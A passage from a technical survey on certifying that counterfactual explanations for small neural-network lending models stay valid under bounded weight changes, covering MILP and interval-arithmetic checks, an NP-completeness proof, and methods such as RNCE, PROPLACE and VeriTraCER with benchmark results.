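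Using $(W-\delta)v$ and $(W+\delta)v$ as the lower and upper ends fails when $v$ is negative, because the ends swap. The ReLU keeps hidden values non-negative, but features may be negative. If two features have values 1 and $-1$, the terms in $\delta$ cancel, so $L$ and $U$ differ only through the bias, and the program treats the first layer's weights as fixed. In fact, changes to these weights can shift the result by up to $2\delta$ in either direction. The program would therefore issue a false certificate without an error message. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by scaling continuous features to run from 0 to 1 and coding categories as zeros and ones. A lender who standardises features to have mean zero would have to replace $\delta x$ with $\delta |x|$ in the first layer.

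If the constant $M$ is too small, the constraints exclude networks that belong to the box and the proof is unsound, while too large a value slows the solver down. Solvers first let each $\xi$ take fractional values, which makes the problem an ordinary linear program, and then split it into cases with $\xi = 0$ and $\xi = 1$ until the bound is good enough. In the fork no value exceeds 1.21. With $M = 1.21$, the linear program gives a lowest output of 0.019, which already suffices for the certificate. With $M = 10$ it gives about $-4.8$, and the solver has to start splitting unless its preprocessing tightens the constraints. Solvers also accept a binary variable that is within about $10^{-5}$ of a whole number, so with $M = 10{,}000$ a neuron that should be off could have a value of 0.1.

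For more than two classes, Jiang and colleagues solve one program per class and compare the resulting output ranges. Each program has its own values for the hidden units, so the comparison is loose even with an exact solver. Minimising the difference between two outputs fixes this, as it does for interval arithmetic, and requires one fewer program.

### Why the problem is hard in general

*Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Marzari, Leofante et al., 2024) proves that deciding whether a counterfactual is not robust is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Given a network, a radius, an input and a threshold $\tau$, the formal problem asks whether the box of networks within that radius contains one that scores the input below $\tau$ and another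 that scores it at least $\tau$. If the base model scores the counterfactual at least $\tau$, it meets the second condition, so the question is whether any network in the box scores the counterfactual below $\tau$.

An answer is easy to check by running the input through the two networks. The hard part of the proof is a translation from 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every clause in a list, each of a form like "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". The proof builds on an older one for input changes, which encodes the assignment in the network's input. Here the input is fixed, so Marzari and colleagues encode the assignment in the weights.

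For each logical variable, the network has a small group of neurons in which a fixed signal passes through two weights. If the first weight is 0, the result is 0, for false. If the first weight is $\delta$ and the second is $1/\delta$, the result is 1, for true. Because weights are continuous, the result could also be 0.5, so another group of neurons outputs 1 only if the value is exactly 0 or 1. Further neurons compute negations and clauses, and a clause outputs 1 only if at least one of its three parts is true. With $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, the final score is

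$$z = (\text{sum of the } n \text{ zero-or-one tests}) + (\text{sum of the } m \text{ clause outputs}) - (n + m) + \tfrac12 .$$

Each test and each clause contributes at most 1, so $z$ reaches $\tfrac12$ only if every value is a proper truth value and every clause holds. Some network in the box therefore scores 0.5 if and only if the formula is satisfiable. In this construction, the base model's decision is a refusal and the goal is to find a network that gives an approval. For a counterfactual, the two decisions are reversed.

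Much of the proof deals with the other weights, which may also vary. A false part of a clause can produce a signal of up to $2\delta$, and a true part may produce only $1 - 2\delta$. After the clause neurons, the signal is at most $8\delta + 2\delta^2$ for a false clause and at least $1 - 4\delta - 4\delta^2$ for a true one. These ranges do not overlap as long as $\delta < 2/25$.

Marzari and colleagues conclude that practical exact algorithms cannot exist, and turn to sampling, but the theorem shows only that no method is fast on every network, however large, unless P = NP. The proof also relies on unusual networks. When $\delta$ is below $2/25$, each contains weights above 12.5 that serve only to amplify a tiny weight. Vidal and Ferry make the general point that NP-hard problems are not necessarily intractable in practice. They report that better algorithms and hardware have together made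 MILP solvers three to six orders of magnitude faster since the early 2000s.

For small networks one can count the difficult cases. With one hidden layer there are none, since interval arithmetic is exact. With two, the fixed input confines each first-layer value $h_l$ to a known range, so the binary variables of that layer have nothing to decide. Let $c_j$ be the lowest value that the output weight of second-layer neuron $j$ can take. Apart from the output bias, the lowest margin is

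$$\min_h \left[\, \sum_{c_j > 0} c_j \max(0, L_j(h)) \;-\; \sum_{c_j < 0} |c_j| \max(0, U_j(h)) \right].$$

The first sum is convex, so linear programming can handle it without binary variables. A neuron needs a binary variable only if it is in the second sum and the sign of $U_j(h)$ depends on $h$. With $s$ such neurons, there are at most $2^s$ linear programs to solve, which is 64 for $s = 6$ and about a million for $s = 20$. A good solver can rule out most of them without solving them.

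### What the checks cost in practice

Jiang and colleagues timed their methods on networks with two hidden layers of 6 to 20 neurons each. RNCE searches the training data for the nearest example that passes the check. MCE-R computes exact counterfactuals at increasing distances until one passes. They report times in seconds for 20 applicants, at a smaller and a larger radius.

| Dataset | Radii | RNCE | MCE-R |
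|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.02 and 0.061 | 15.6 and 218 | 18.8 and 37.5 |
| Criminal recidivism | 0.02 and 0.079 | 4.1 and 48.1 | 2.4 and 9.2 |
| Consumer credit | 0.02 and 0.091 | 3.4 and 163 | 1.3 and 2.8 |
| Home equity loans (HELOC) | 0.02 and 0.04 | 32.8 and 671 | 13.1 and 19.4 |

At the smaller radius, the proof takes a practical amount of time. ROAR, which provides no proof, took between 1.7 and 20 seconds for the same task. At the larger radius, RNCE became 12 to 47 times slower, while MCE-R became only 1.5 to 4 times slower.

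This difference suggests that most of the extra time comes from running more checks. As the radius grows, fewer training examples pass, so RNCE has to check more of them for each applicant. Logistic regression isolates this effect because its check has no binary variables. On HELOC, RNCE with a logistic regression took 1.5 seconds at a radius of 0.019 and 27.7 seconds at 0.07. NP-completeness cannot explain this eighteenfold increase for a linear model, although Jiang and colleagues attribute the slowdown at larger radii partly to it.

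The binary variables make each check slower. One variant of RNCE checks the whole training set in advance, which took 3.2 seconds on HELOC for the logistic regression and 44 seconds for the neural network. With a few thousand training examples, that is about 10 milliseconds per check for the neural network. A larger radius can increase the time, because it widens the ranges and leaves more neurons that might be on or off.

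Checking in advance also changes how running time grows with the number of applicants. When RNCE checked candidates only as they came up, 100 HELOC applicants took 56 seconds and about 2,000 took 1,052. With the training set checked beforehand, each group took 44 seconds, and the lookups for all 2,000 took only about a hundredth of a second. A lender with many applicants then needs to do the proof only once for each new model and radius. Checking in advance wastes time when there are few applicants and the dataset is large. On the consumer credit data, the advance check took 268 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for 100 applicants without it.

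A lender may prefer to know the largest radius at which a counterfactual still holds. If a counterfactual holds throughout a box, it also holds throughout every smaller box inside it, so a search can double the radius until the check fails and then repeatedly halve the remaining interval. Marzari and colleagues ran such a search with the MILP check. Starting from 0.0001, finding a radius near 0.1 to within 0.0001 requires solving about 20 mixed-integer programs.

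### How fast the ranges widen

Interval arithmetic needs no solver, but its ranges grow with every layer. Suppose each value $l$ from the previous layer lies within $r_l$ of a midpoint $\mu_l$. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, use formulas that Rump published in 1999, by which the sum at neuron $j$ lies within

$$r'_j = \sum_l |W_{jl}|\, r_l \;+\; \delta \sum_l \left(|\mu_l| + r_l\right) \;+\; \delta$$

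of its own midpoint. The first term is the old uncertainty passing through the weights, the second is what this layer's weights add, and the last comes from the bias. The calculation takes at most four times as long as running the network once. It gives up a little precision for speed: for the product of two ranges from 0.9 to 1.1 it returns 0.79 to 1.21, although the product never falls below 0.81.

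Now let every layer have $n$ neurons that are all on, let the absolute weights into each neuron add up to $S$, and let all the values have midpoint $\mu$ and half-width $r$. Then

$$r' = (S + n\delta)\, r + \delta\,(n\mu + 1),$$

so each layer multiplies the existing uncertainty by $S + n\delta$ and adds some of its own. The growth is exponential in depth, and the factor rises with layer width. At the usual random starting weights for ReLU networks, which have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$, $S$ is about $1.13\sqrt{n}$. Those starting weights keep the typical size of the signal the same from layer to layer, so the ranges grow relative to the signal. For $\delta = 0.02$:

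| Neurons per layer | $S$ | $n\delta$ | Growth per layer | Growth over three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 5.4 | 160 |
| 100 | 11.3 | 2 | 13.3 | 2,300 |
| 1,000 | 35.7 | 20 | 55.7 | 173,000 |

A neuron that stays off in every network contributes nothing to the next layer. If half the neurons in each layer stay off in every network, the growth factor per layer halves and the factor over three layers falls to an eighth, which is still about 290 for layers of 100 neurons. Training also changes the weights, so these figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, not predictions for a given model.

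Part of the growth is real, since the worst network in the box gets worse with depth. The rest is looseness, because interval arithmetic adds the absolute sizes of effects that partly cancel. For two successive layers of random weights with every neuron on, this overstates the effect of uncertainty in the values entering them by a factor of about $0.8\sqrt{n}$, which is 3.6 for 20 neurons and 8 for 100.

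Uncertainty in an early layer passes through more multiplications than uncertainty in a late one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest box they can certify, letting each weight have its own range. They expect this to produce narrow ranges in the early layers and wide ones near the output, with the early layers of a deep network effectively frozen.

### Cheaper sound bounds

Certified bounds for weight changes were developed before they were used for counterfactuals. *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng and colleagues, 2020) computes a bound within which an adversary can change the weights without causing the error they want. The paper also connects this to quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory. Rounding moves each weight by at most half a step, so the rounded weights stay within a box around the original weights.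 If the largest weight in each layer is 1, a common 8-bit scheme moves no weight by more than about 0.004, and a 4-bit scheme moves weights by up to 0.07. A counterfactual with a certificate at 0.02 would therefore survive 8-bit rounding, but the certificate would not cover 4-bit rounding.

In the same year, *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), the paper behind the auto_LiRPA software, extended linear relaxation from inputs to weights. Meyer and colleagues later used linear bounds of this kind for counterfactuals. With uncertain weights, the method also has to bound products of two uncertain numbers. If $w \ge w_0$ and $v \ge v_0$, then $(w - w_0)(v - v_0) \ge 0$, and multiplying out gives

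$$wv \ge w_0 v + v_0 w - w_0 v_0 ,$$

which is linear in $w$ and $v$. In the fork, such bounds lead to $0.81h$ for one branch and $1.21h$ for the other. The method subtracts them before putting in a number for $h$, and so arrives at the exact answer of 0.06 without a solver. It loses precision at neurons that may be on or off. If a neuron's sum lies between $-1$ and 1, the best linear upper bound on its output is a straight line that is 0.5 too high when the sum is zero.

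A linear bound also works with an $\ell_2$ limit on the weight change, because the dual norm gives its minimum over the $\ell_2$ ball. The auto_LiRPA paper used this to bound how much a network's loss can rise within a small ball around the trained weights. The goal was to train networks whose loss stays flat in that ball, and the paper did not test counterfactuals.

*Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) gives worst-case bounds on the gap between two classes when the weights change in a single layer, in selected layers or in all layers. If retraining changes only the last layer, the hidden values for a given counterfactual are constant and the model is linear in the parameters that can change, so the dual-norm rule gives an exact certificate for a network of any size.

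Branch and bound refines a loose bound by dividing the problem into cases. Marzari and colleagues did this on a tiny synthetic network by repeatedly halving the range of each weight and applying interval arithmetic to each piece. After seven rounds, about 92% of the pieces were certain to approve, and the ten undecided pieces made up the other 8%. This doesn't scale, because halving the range of every weight once produces $2^d$ pieces for $d$ weights, and a HELOC network with two layers of 20 neurons has 881 weights and biases. A MILP solver instead splits on the states of at most 40 neurons.

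Exact solvers are best kept for cases that a faster bound cannot decide. BFAVerifier, the tool presented in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), works this way. A bit-flip attack disturbs a memory chip until a stored bit changes, which can turn a weight of 85 into $-43$. BFAVerifier bounds the outputs with a linear relaxation that treats the attacked weight as unknown, and calls an exact MILP only if the relaxation is inconclusive. The relaxation was up to 30 times faster than analysing each possible altered network separately, and it proved a similar number of cases. The same order would suit counterfactuals. One pass of interval arithmetic would confirm the clearly robust ones, testing a few networks from the corners of the box would reveal many of the non-robust ones, and only the rest would need a solver.

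Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute a box of weights in which a network provably keeps a required accuracy on its old task. They then keep every later update inside the box by moving any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest end. If a lender retrained this way, every new model would be in the box, and every counterfactual certified for that box would remain valid. However, staying in the box limits what the model can learn. In one test on handwritten digits, a network confined to its box reached an accuracy of only 0.20 on a second pair of digits. Using data from the second task to decide which weights could move raised this to 0.73. Learning new digits is a harsher test than retraining on another year of loan data, but both involve the same trade-off. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, using the largest box around a trained policy in which every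 policy acts safely in a given set of states.

### Network sizes

The sizes that researchers have verified against weight changes depend heavily on how many weights may change.

| Work | Network | What may change | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | two hidden layers of 6 to 20 neurons | every weight and bias | exact MILP |
| Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues | two small convolutional layers and one dense layer | every weight and bias | interval arithmetic |
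| Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues | ResNet18, an image network; text classifiers on language-model embeddings | only the final classifier | interval arithmetic |
| Zhang and colleagues | 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons, 4 to 8 bits per weight | one parameter by default | linear relaxation, then exact MILP |

The convolutional network is the largest one here in which all parameters may change at once, and finding its box took about 13 seconds. Interval arithmetic remains sound for its shared weights but gives looser bounds. The ResNet18 and language-model results concern a small classifier on top of fixed features. The 5,120-neuron result from Zhang and colleagues allows one weight to change by a large amount while the rest stay fixed, whereas retraining changes nearly all weights slightly.

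Network sizes reported in the literature on input changes do not carry over to weight changes. When the input changes, uncertainty enters only at the first layer and has as many dimensions as the input, which is 21 for HELOC. When the weights change, each layer adds uncertainty, which has up to 881 dimensions in the networks of Jiang and colleagues.

For tabular data of this kind, a lender may need only a small network, or perhaps only a logistic regression, for which the exact certificate takes one line of arithmetic. In cross-validation, the networks of Jiang and colleagues were more accurate than logistic regression by 1.9 percentage points on census income, 1.1 on criminal recidivism, 0.8 on consumer credit and 0.3 on HELOC, where accuracy varied by 1.5 points between folds.

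## Generating counterfactuals that carry a proof

A certificate check tests an existing counterfactual, and the nearest counterfactual hardly ever passes. Jiang and colleagues computed exact nearest counterfactuals on four datasets, and none passed at a radius of 0.02. A lender who wants certified counterfactuals has to build the check into the search. The lender can push an ordinary method further until its result passes, pick a training example that passes, or search directly for the nearest point that every model in the box classifies as an approval. The lender can also train the model so that more counterfactuals pass.

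### Pushing an ordinary method further

Jiang and colleagues (2022) run an existing method, the base method, in a loop. Each round generates a counterfactual and checks it. If the check fails, the loop changes a setting of the base method so that the next counterfactual lies further from the applicant. It stops when a counterfactual passes or after a fixed number of rounds.

The base method therefore needs a setting that trades distance against score. In a gradient search like that of Wachter and colleagues, the loop gives more weight to the part of the loss that rewards validity. In the MILP method, which computes the exact nearest counterfactual, the loop raises the score that the counterfactual must reach. On average, the loop took 25 rounds with the gradient search, 35 with the MILP method, and 6 with PROTO, a gradient method that pulls the counterfactual towards typical examples of the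 desired class.

The loop can run out of rounds even though a certified counterfactual exists. The 2022 version then reports that it found none. The 2024 version returns its last candidate instead, on the assumption that each candidate is more robust than the one before. Its output may therefore lack a proof, so the lender has to keep the result of the final check along with the counterfactual.

Such failures were common with gradient methods in the 2024 tests. On census income at a radius of 0.061, none of the counterfactuals from the gradient search passed, and 9% of those from PROTO did. On criminal recidivism at 0.079, 67% from the gradient search and 84% from PROTO passed. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the gradient searches get stuck in local optima. With the MILP method inside the loop, a combination they call MCE-R, every counterfactual passed at the radius it was built for.

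Even MCE-R doesn't always find the nearest certified point. It finds the nearest point with a given score under the base model, and that score is only a rough guide to robustness. In the linear model from earlier, with debt 0.7, income 0.5 and $\delta = 0.1$, increasing the weight on income from 1 to 1.01 makes income slightly more effective than debt at raising the score. The MILP method therefore changes only income in every round. The loop ends once income has risen by about 0.35, although cutting debt by 0.29 would have been enough for a certificate.

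### Searching the training data

RNCE (robust nearest-neighbour counterfactual explanations) looks for the counterfactual among people whose data the lender already holds. It first builds the interval abstraction for the chosen radius. It then collects all training examples that the base model approves and stores them in a k-d tree, a data structure that finds near neighbours without comparing every pair of points. Finally, it checks these examples in order of distance from the applicant, starting with the nearest, until one passes. If the lender has checked the whole training set in advance, the first neighbour is already certified. With a radius of zero, RNCE reduces to a plain nearest-neighbour search.

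The certified example $x'$ may lie further away than necessary, so RNCE has an optional line search. It tries points on the straight line back towards the applicant,

$$a\,x' + (1 - a)\,x ,$$

lowering $a$ from 1 in steps of 0.05, and moves the counterfactual only to points that pass the check.

The line search helped less than one might expect. At the smaller radius it cut the average distance on HELOC from 0.083 to 0.080, and on census income from 0.057 to 0.049. At the larger radius it made a difference only on census income, and the average distances on the other three datasets are identical to three decimals with and without it. This surprisingly suggests that almost every certified example was right at the edge of the certified region. The straight line to the applicant may also be a poor direction to search, since MCE-R found certified points on HELOC at a third of the distance.

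The line search can also remove a safety margin that the lender didn't plan but might want. Jiang and colleagues ran RNCE on a logistic regression for criminal recidivism with a radius of 0.01, which was too small to cover some of the retraining. The line search lowered the share of counterfactuals that stayed valid after retraining from 86.1% to 78.1%, while reducing the average distance only from 0.035 to 0.033. All of the counterfactuals, with or without the line search, had a valid certificate for the 0.01 radius.

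Categorical features pose another difficulty, because a point halfway between a homeowner and a tenant has a value of 0.5 for a feature that can only be 0 or 1. HELOC has only continuous features, but on other data a lender would need to round such values and repeat the check.

RNCE always returns a certified counterfactual if at least one training example has a certificate for the desired decision. It is complete only relative to the training data, because when no training example passes, it misses any certified point that exists elsewhere in the feature space. Checking the training set once is enough to determine whether the guarantee holds for every applicant.

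### Alternating between a counterfactual and the worst model

Jiang, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation*, proposed PROPLACE, which makes the certificate a constraint of the search. Write $z_{\theta'}(x')$ for the margin that a model with weights $\theta'$ gives to $x'$. PROPLACE solves

$$\min_{x' \in P} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{\theta' \in \Delta} z_{\theta'}(x') \ge 0 ,$$

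where $P$ is a region of plausible inputs. To build $P$, the method finds the $k$ certified training examples nearest to the applicant. The region consists of all weighted averages of these examples and the applicant's own data, which is their convex hull. The certified examples tend to lie deep among approved applicants, so a region without the applicant would contain only distant counterfactuals. Nothing guarantees that an average of real people looks like a real person, as there may be a gap in the data between them, but the region does exclude most odd combinations of features.

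The constraint covers infinitely many models, so PROPLACE keeps a short list of them. The list starts with the base model alone, and the method repeats these steps:

1. Find the nearest point in $P$ that every model on the list approves.
2. Find the model in the box that gives this point the lowest margin.
3. If that margin is at least zero, return the point. Otherwise add the model to the list and go back to the first step.

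The algorithm returns the nearest certified point in the region. Step 1 imposes only some of the constraints, so its solution is never further away than the nearest certified point. If that solution satisfies all the constraints, it must therefore be the nearest certified point. Neither MCE-R nor RNCE guarantees this.

PROPLACE and RNCE give different answers for the linear model with weights of $-1$ on debt and 1 on income. Suppose the only certified training example near the applicant has debt 0.7 and income 1, so the region is the line segment on which debt is 0.7 and income runs from 0.5 to 1. PROPLACE first proposes an income of 0.7. The worst model in the box has weights of $-1.1$ and 0.9 and gives this point a margin of $-0.14$, so PROPLACE adds that model to its list. It next proposes an income of $0.77/0.9 \approx 0.856$, where the worst margin is zero, and stops. RNCE would return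 an income of 1, or 0.875 after a line search in steps of 5% of the distance. Neither method finds the smaller change, which is to cut debt by about 0.29, because no certified example lies in that direction.

One extra model is enough in this example because the same model is worst at every point with positive features. In a neural network, the worst model can change from point to point, so the list may grow. Each model on the list adds a complete copy of the network to the program in step 1. For a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, each round adds 40 binary variables.

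The paper describes step 2 as a MILP, but its formulas multiply unknown weights by unknown hidden values, so the program is not linear from the second layer on. The encoding from the previous section avoids this problem. Its solution gives the hidden values of the worst network, from which one can work out the weights to add to the list.

Like RNCE, PROPLACE is complete if some training example has a certificate. That example is a corner of the region, and every model in the box classifies it as approved, so step 1 always has a solution. This guarantee can fail if the lender adds further constraints. For example, PROPLACE can fix features such as age or sex, but this rules out certified examples with different values and may leave none. Building the region only from certified examples that share the applicant's fixed features would restore the guarantee, if any exist.

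Jiang and colleagues also prove that the alternation ends. Step 1 must demand a small positive margin $\sigma$, and step 2 must accept a worst margin of $\sigma - t$, where $t$ is smaller than $\sigma$. Suppose a proposal fails. The model that rejects it gives it a margin below $\sigma - t$, but gives every later proposal at least $\sigma$. If the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, any later proposal must be more than $t/L$ away from the failed one. Only finitely many points with this spacing fit into a region of radius $R$. Comparing volumes shows that the number of failed proposals $m$ satisfies

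$$m < \left(\frac{2RL}{t} + 1\right)^{d},$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The proof takes $L$ from the base model but applies it to the models on the list, so $L$ should hold for the whole box. Such an $L$ exists because the weights in the box are bounded. The formula is useless for predicting running time. With the 21 features of HELOC and $2RL/t = 9$, the bound is $10^{21}$ rounds.

### Access to the model and the data

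All these methods need the model's weights to run the robustness check. MCE-R needs nothing else, whereas RNCE and PROPLACE also need the training data. Jiang and colleagues list this access requirement as a limitation and regard model developers as the main users. An applicant or consumer group that can only submit inputs and see the decisions cannot produce or verify a certificate. An auditor who has the weights but not the training data can still recheck any counterfactual the lender issues.

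RNCE also raises a privacy problem, because without the line search it returns an actual person's record from the training data as the counterfactual. That person may also differ from the applicant in age or other features the applicant can't change, and the published algorithm has no step to prevent this.

### Distance, survival and plausibility

In 2024, Jiang and colleagues compared eleven methods on the census income, criminal recidivism, consumer credit and HELOC datasets. They trained small neural networks on half of each, drew 20 refused applicants at random, and repeated the draw five times. They then measured the counterfactuals' survival on 15 retrained models. They trained some of these from scratch on both halves and some from scratch on the first half with 1% of the data missing. They produced the rest by continuing to train the base model on a tenth of the second half.

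The smaller radius was 0.02 on every dataset. The authors had raised it until all certified counterfactuals for a separate set of applicants survived retraining, so high survival in the test is partly a result of how they chose the radius. They based the larger radius on measured weight changes. On HELOC it was 0.04, and the results were as follows, with RNCE run without its line search.

| Method on HELOC | Survival | Certified at 0.02 | Certified at 0.04 | Distance | Local outlier factor |
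|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact nearest counterfactual | 22% | 0% | 0% | 0.014 | 1.40 |
| Nearest approved training example | 35.9% | 0% | 0% | 0.053 | 1.05 |
| Robust Bayesian Recourse | 58.7% | 0% | 0% | 0.038 | 1.08 |
| ST-CE | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0.078 | 1.04 |
| ROAR | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.454 | 6.94 |
| MCE-R for 0.02 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.031 | 1.94 |
| MCE-R for 0.04 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.049 | 3.04 |
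| RNCE for 0.02 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.083 | 1.04 |
| RNCE for 0.04 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.150 | 1.13 |

The certificate more than doubles the distance to the nearest counterfactual, from 0.014 to 0.031, and raises survival from 22% to 100%. The gain depends not only on distance but also on the direction in which the counterfactual moves, which the check helps to select. The nearest approved training example, at 0.053, is further away than the MCE-R counterfactual but survives only 35.9% of the time.

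The larger radius makes the counterfactuals 1.6 to 1.8 times as distant. It does not improve measured survival, which is already 100%, but it gives the lender a guarantee that covers a larger set of models.

ST-CE also selects training examples, but it does so by measuring how stable the score is around them. It matched RNCE almost exactly in survival, distance and plausibility, although only 40% of its counterfactuals had a certificate at 0.02. On this evidence, a lender gains little from RNCE's proof if it cares only about average survival, but the proof is worth having if it wants to make a promise to each applicant.

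ROAR's distance of 0.454 should be treated with some caution, because in the tests of PROPLACE, also on HELOC with two hidden layers, ROAR needed only 0.109 for a survival rate of 98%. The distance evidently depends a great deal on ROAR's implementation and settings. ROAR's linear approximation of the network may also affect it. On logistic regression, which needs no approximation, ROAR's distance on HELOC was 0.089, not far above the 0.070 that RNCE needed at a radius of 0.07.

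On the other datasets, MCE-R and RNCE differ in how they affect plausibility. Each cell gives the average distance, with the local outlier factor in brackets. The larger radius was 0.061 on census income, 0.079 on recidivism and 0.091 on consumer credit.

| Dataset | Exact nearest | MCE-R, smaller radius | MCE-R, larger radius | RNCE, smaller radius | RNCE, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
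| Census income | 0.009 (1.41) | 0.021 (1.65) | 0.051 (2.91) | 0.057 (1.32) | 0.122 (2.78) |
| Criminal recidivism | 0.019 (1.79) | 0.035 (1.68) | 0.096 (2.81) | 0.039 (1.26) | 0.088 (1.11) |
| Consumer credit | 0.016 (1.40) | 0.022 (1.48) | 0.032 (1.86) | 0.040 (1.07) | 0.084 (1.22) |
| HELOC | 0.014 (1.40) | 0.031 (1.94) | 0.049 (3.04) | 0.083 (1.04) | 0.150 (1.13) |

MCE-R usually gives the nearest certified counterfactuals, but at the larger radius they are outliers on every dataset. This is probably because minimising the $\ell_1$ distance concentrates the change on a few features, and changing these further produces combinations that hardly anyone has. In their 2022 tests, Jiang and colleagues found the same on two of four datasets, the two with the largest radius. The certificate reduced the share of MILP counterfactuals that were inliers from 98% to 26% on a diabetes dataset, and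 from 78% to 6% on small-business loans. On the other two datasets, all the counterfactuals remained inliers.

RNCE's counterfactuals stay close to the data except on census income at the larger radius, where their outlier factor is 2.78. A training example can itself be an outlier, and the few that pass a strict check may well be extreme cases. On criminal recidivism at the larger radius, RNCE's counterfactuals are closer to the applicant than MCE-R's, with a distance of 0.088 against 0.096. Since RNCE can choose only from the training data, MCE-R must have missed nearer certified points for at least some applicants.

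The extra distance needed for a certificate doesn't simply grow with the radius. Consumer credit has the largest radius of the four, 0.091, but its MCE-R counterfactuals are only twice as far away as the nearest ones. On census income, where the radius is 0.061, they are more than five times as far away.

This comparison did not include PROPLACE. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, with 50 applicants per dataset and 20 retrained models, all of PROPLACE's counterfactuals had a certificate and all survived. On HELOC, their distance was 0.057, against 0.044 for the loop around the MILP method, but their outlier factor was 1.04, against 2.48. On recidivism and consumer credit, they were slightly closer and more plausible than the loop's. Jiang and colleagues tuned every method for survival in these tests, so the distances don't match those in the tables above.

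RNCE also works with more than two classes. On California house prices split into three bands, the nearest training example of the desired class survived 18.1% of the time, at a distance of 0.032. With a radius of 0.04, RNCE's counterfactuals survived 100% of the time at a distance of 0.053, but the outlier factor rose from 1.10 to 1.33.

### Training the model so that certificates are easier to get

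So far the base model has been fixed, but whether a certificate is possible can depend on which model the lender trains. Meyer and colleagues therefore developed VeriTraCER, which trains the model together with a generator, a second neural network that takes an applicant's data and outputs a counterfactual. VeriTraCER takes the idea of joint training from an earlier method, CounterNet, and adds a term for robustness.

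In each pass through the data, the current generator produces a counterfactual for every training example. The method then adjusts the model to reduce the first of these losses and the generator to reduce the second:

$$\ell_{\text{model}} = \lambda_1\, \ell_{\text{accuracy}} + \lambda_2\, \ell_{\text{robust}}, \qquad \ell_{\text{generator}} = \lambda_3\, \ell_{\text{distance}} + \lambda_4\, \ell_{\text{valid}} + \lambda_2\, \ell_{\text{robust}} .$$

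The robustness term is the largest squared error of any allowed model on the counterfactual. Computing it exactly would be too slow, so the method minimises a provable upper bound on it. If the bound is small, every allowed model gives the counterfactual a score close to the desired one.

As before, Meyer and colleagues consider only the models in the box that leave the original decision unchanged. The bound then requires solving a linear program for every training example. An ordinary solver would be slow and would not supply the gradients that training needs, so they use a greedy procedure. It first sets every parameter to the end of its range that most favours the original decision. It then moves parameters the other way, starting with those that weaken the counterfactual most for each unit they take off the original input's margin, until that margin is zero. In their linear example, the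 margin starts at 13 for the original input and $-13$ for the counterfactual. Lowering one weight from 3 to $-0.25$ brings both to zero, which is the worst case found earlier.

VeriTraCER gives each layer its own radius, a fixed fraction of the norm of that layer's weights. With a single fixed radius, training could make certificates easier to obtain just by scaling up the weights. For example, multiplying both weights of the linear model $-x_1 + x_2$ by ten leaves all its decisions unchanged. But with debt at 0.7 and $\delta = 0.1$, it lowers the income needed for a certificate from 0.856 to 0.714, because the same radius is now small relative to the weights. Every certificate with a fixed radius has this problem, since 0.02 may be a large change for one network and a trivial one for another.

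The share of certified counterfactuals rose to 70% on HELOC, 81% on Taiwanese credit-card data and 97% on data about students in online courses. CounterNet's share was 26% on HELOC and zero on the other two. With ordinarily trained models, the share was zero on all three datasets for both ROAR and SNS, which looks for counterfactuals where the score changes slowly. These shares aren't comparable with those of Jiang and colleagues, because the radii differ and the certificate excludes models that reverse the original decision.

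Measured survival improved much less. On HELOC models trained with different random starting weights, 93% of VeriTraCER's counterfactuals survived, compared with 92% of CounterNet's. When 1% of the training data was missing, VeriTraCER's survival rate on HELOC was 86%, below CounterNet's 91% and SNS's 94%.

Meyer and colleagues also continued training on shifted data. They first trained a model on normal and suspect fetal heart recordings, then added pathological ones. The survival rate was 98.7% for VeriTraCER, 98.1% for CounterNet, 57% for ROAR and 41% for SNS. On life-expectancy data that gained several later years, the rates were 99.5%, 96.7%, 88.4% and 84.6%, in the same order. CounterNet does nearly as well as VeriTraCER in these tests, so most of the advantage over ROAR and SNS seems to come from training the model and the generator together rather than from the verified bound.

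Training with a tighter bound did not reliably help either. On the Taiwanese data, Meyer and colleagues certified 90% of counterfactuals when they trained with plain interval arithmetic and 81% when they trained with the tighter bound, even though they used the tighter bound to check both. Accuracy differed by less than a percentage point.

VeriTraCER's counterfactuals are further from the original input than those of methods that search for each applicant separately. On HELOC the average distance was 0.099, compared with 0.107 for CounterNet, 0.041 for SNS and 0.032 for ROAR. On the other four datasets VeriTraCER had the largest distance of the four methods. Training took about 15 to 23 times as long as ordinary training, or 14 minutes instead of one on HELOC, but the finished generator takes less than a millisecond per applicant. The lender must also replace its existing model, or at least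 retrain it with the robustness term if it uses a fixed generator.

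## Statistical certificates from randomly perturbed weights

Because the exact check is NP-complete, Marzari and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test called APΔS (Approximate Plausible Δ-Shift). To test a counterfactual at radius $\delta$, APΔS changes each weight and bias of the base model by a separate random amount between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, then runs the counterfactual through the resulting network. It repeats this $n$ times and certifies the counterfactual only if all $n$ networks assign it to the target class.

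The test needs no solver and no encoding of the network, so it works for any model with numerical weights. It is weaker than a proof because approval by all $n$ networks indicates that refusals are rare in the box but does not rule them out.

### How many draws are enough

Let $p$ be the fraction of the box, measured by volume, that approves the counterfactual. A network drawn uniformly from the box approves with probability $p$, and $n$ independent draws all approve with probability $p^n$. If $p$ is below some target $R$, the chance of passing the test is therefore less than $R^n$. To limit this chance to $1 - \alpha$, the lender needs

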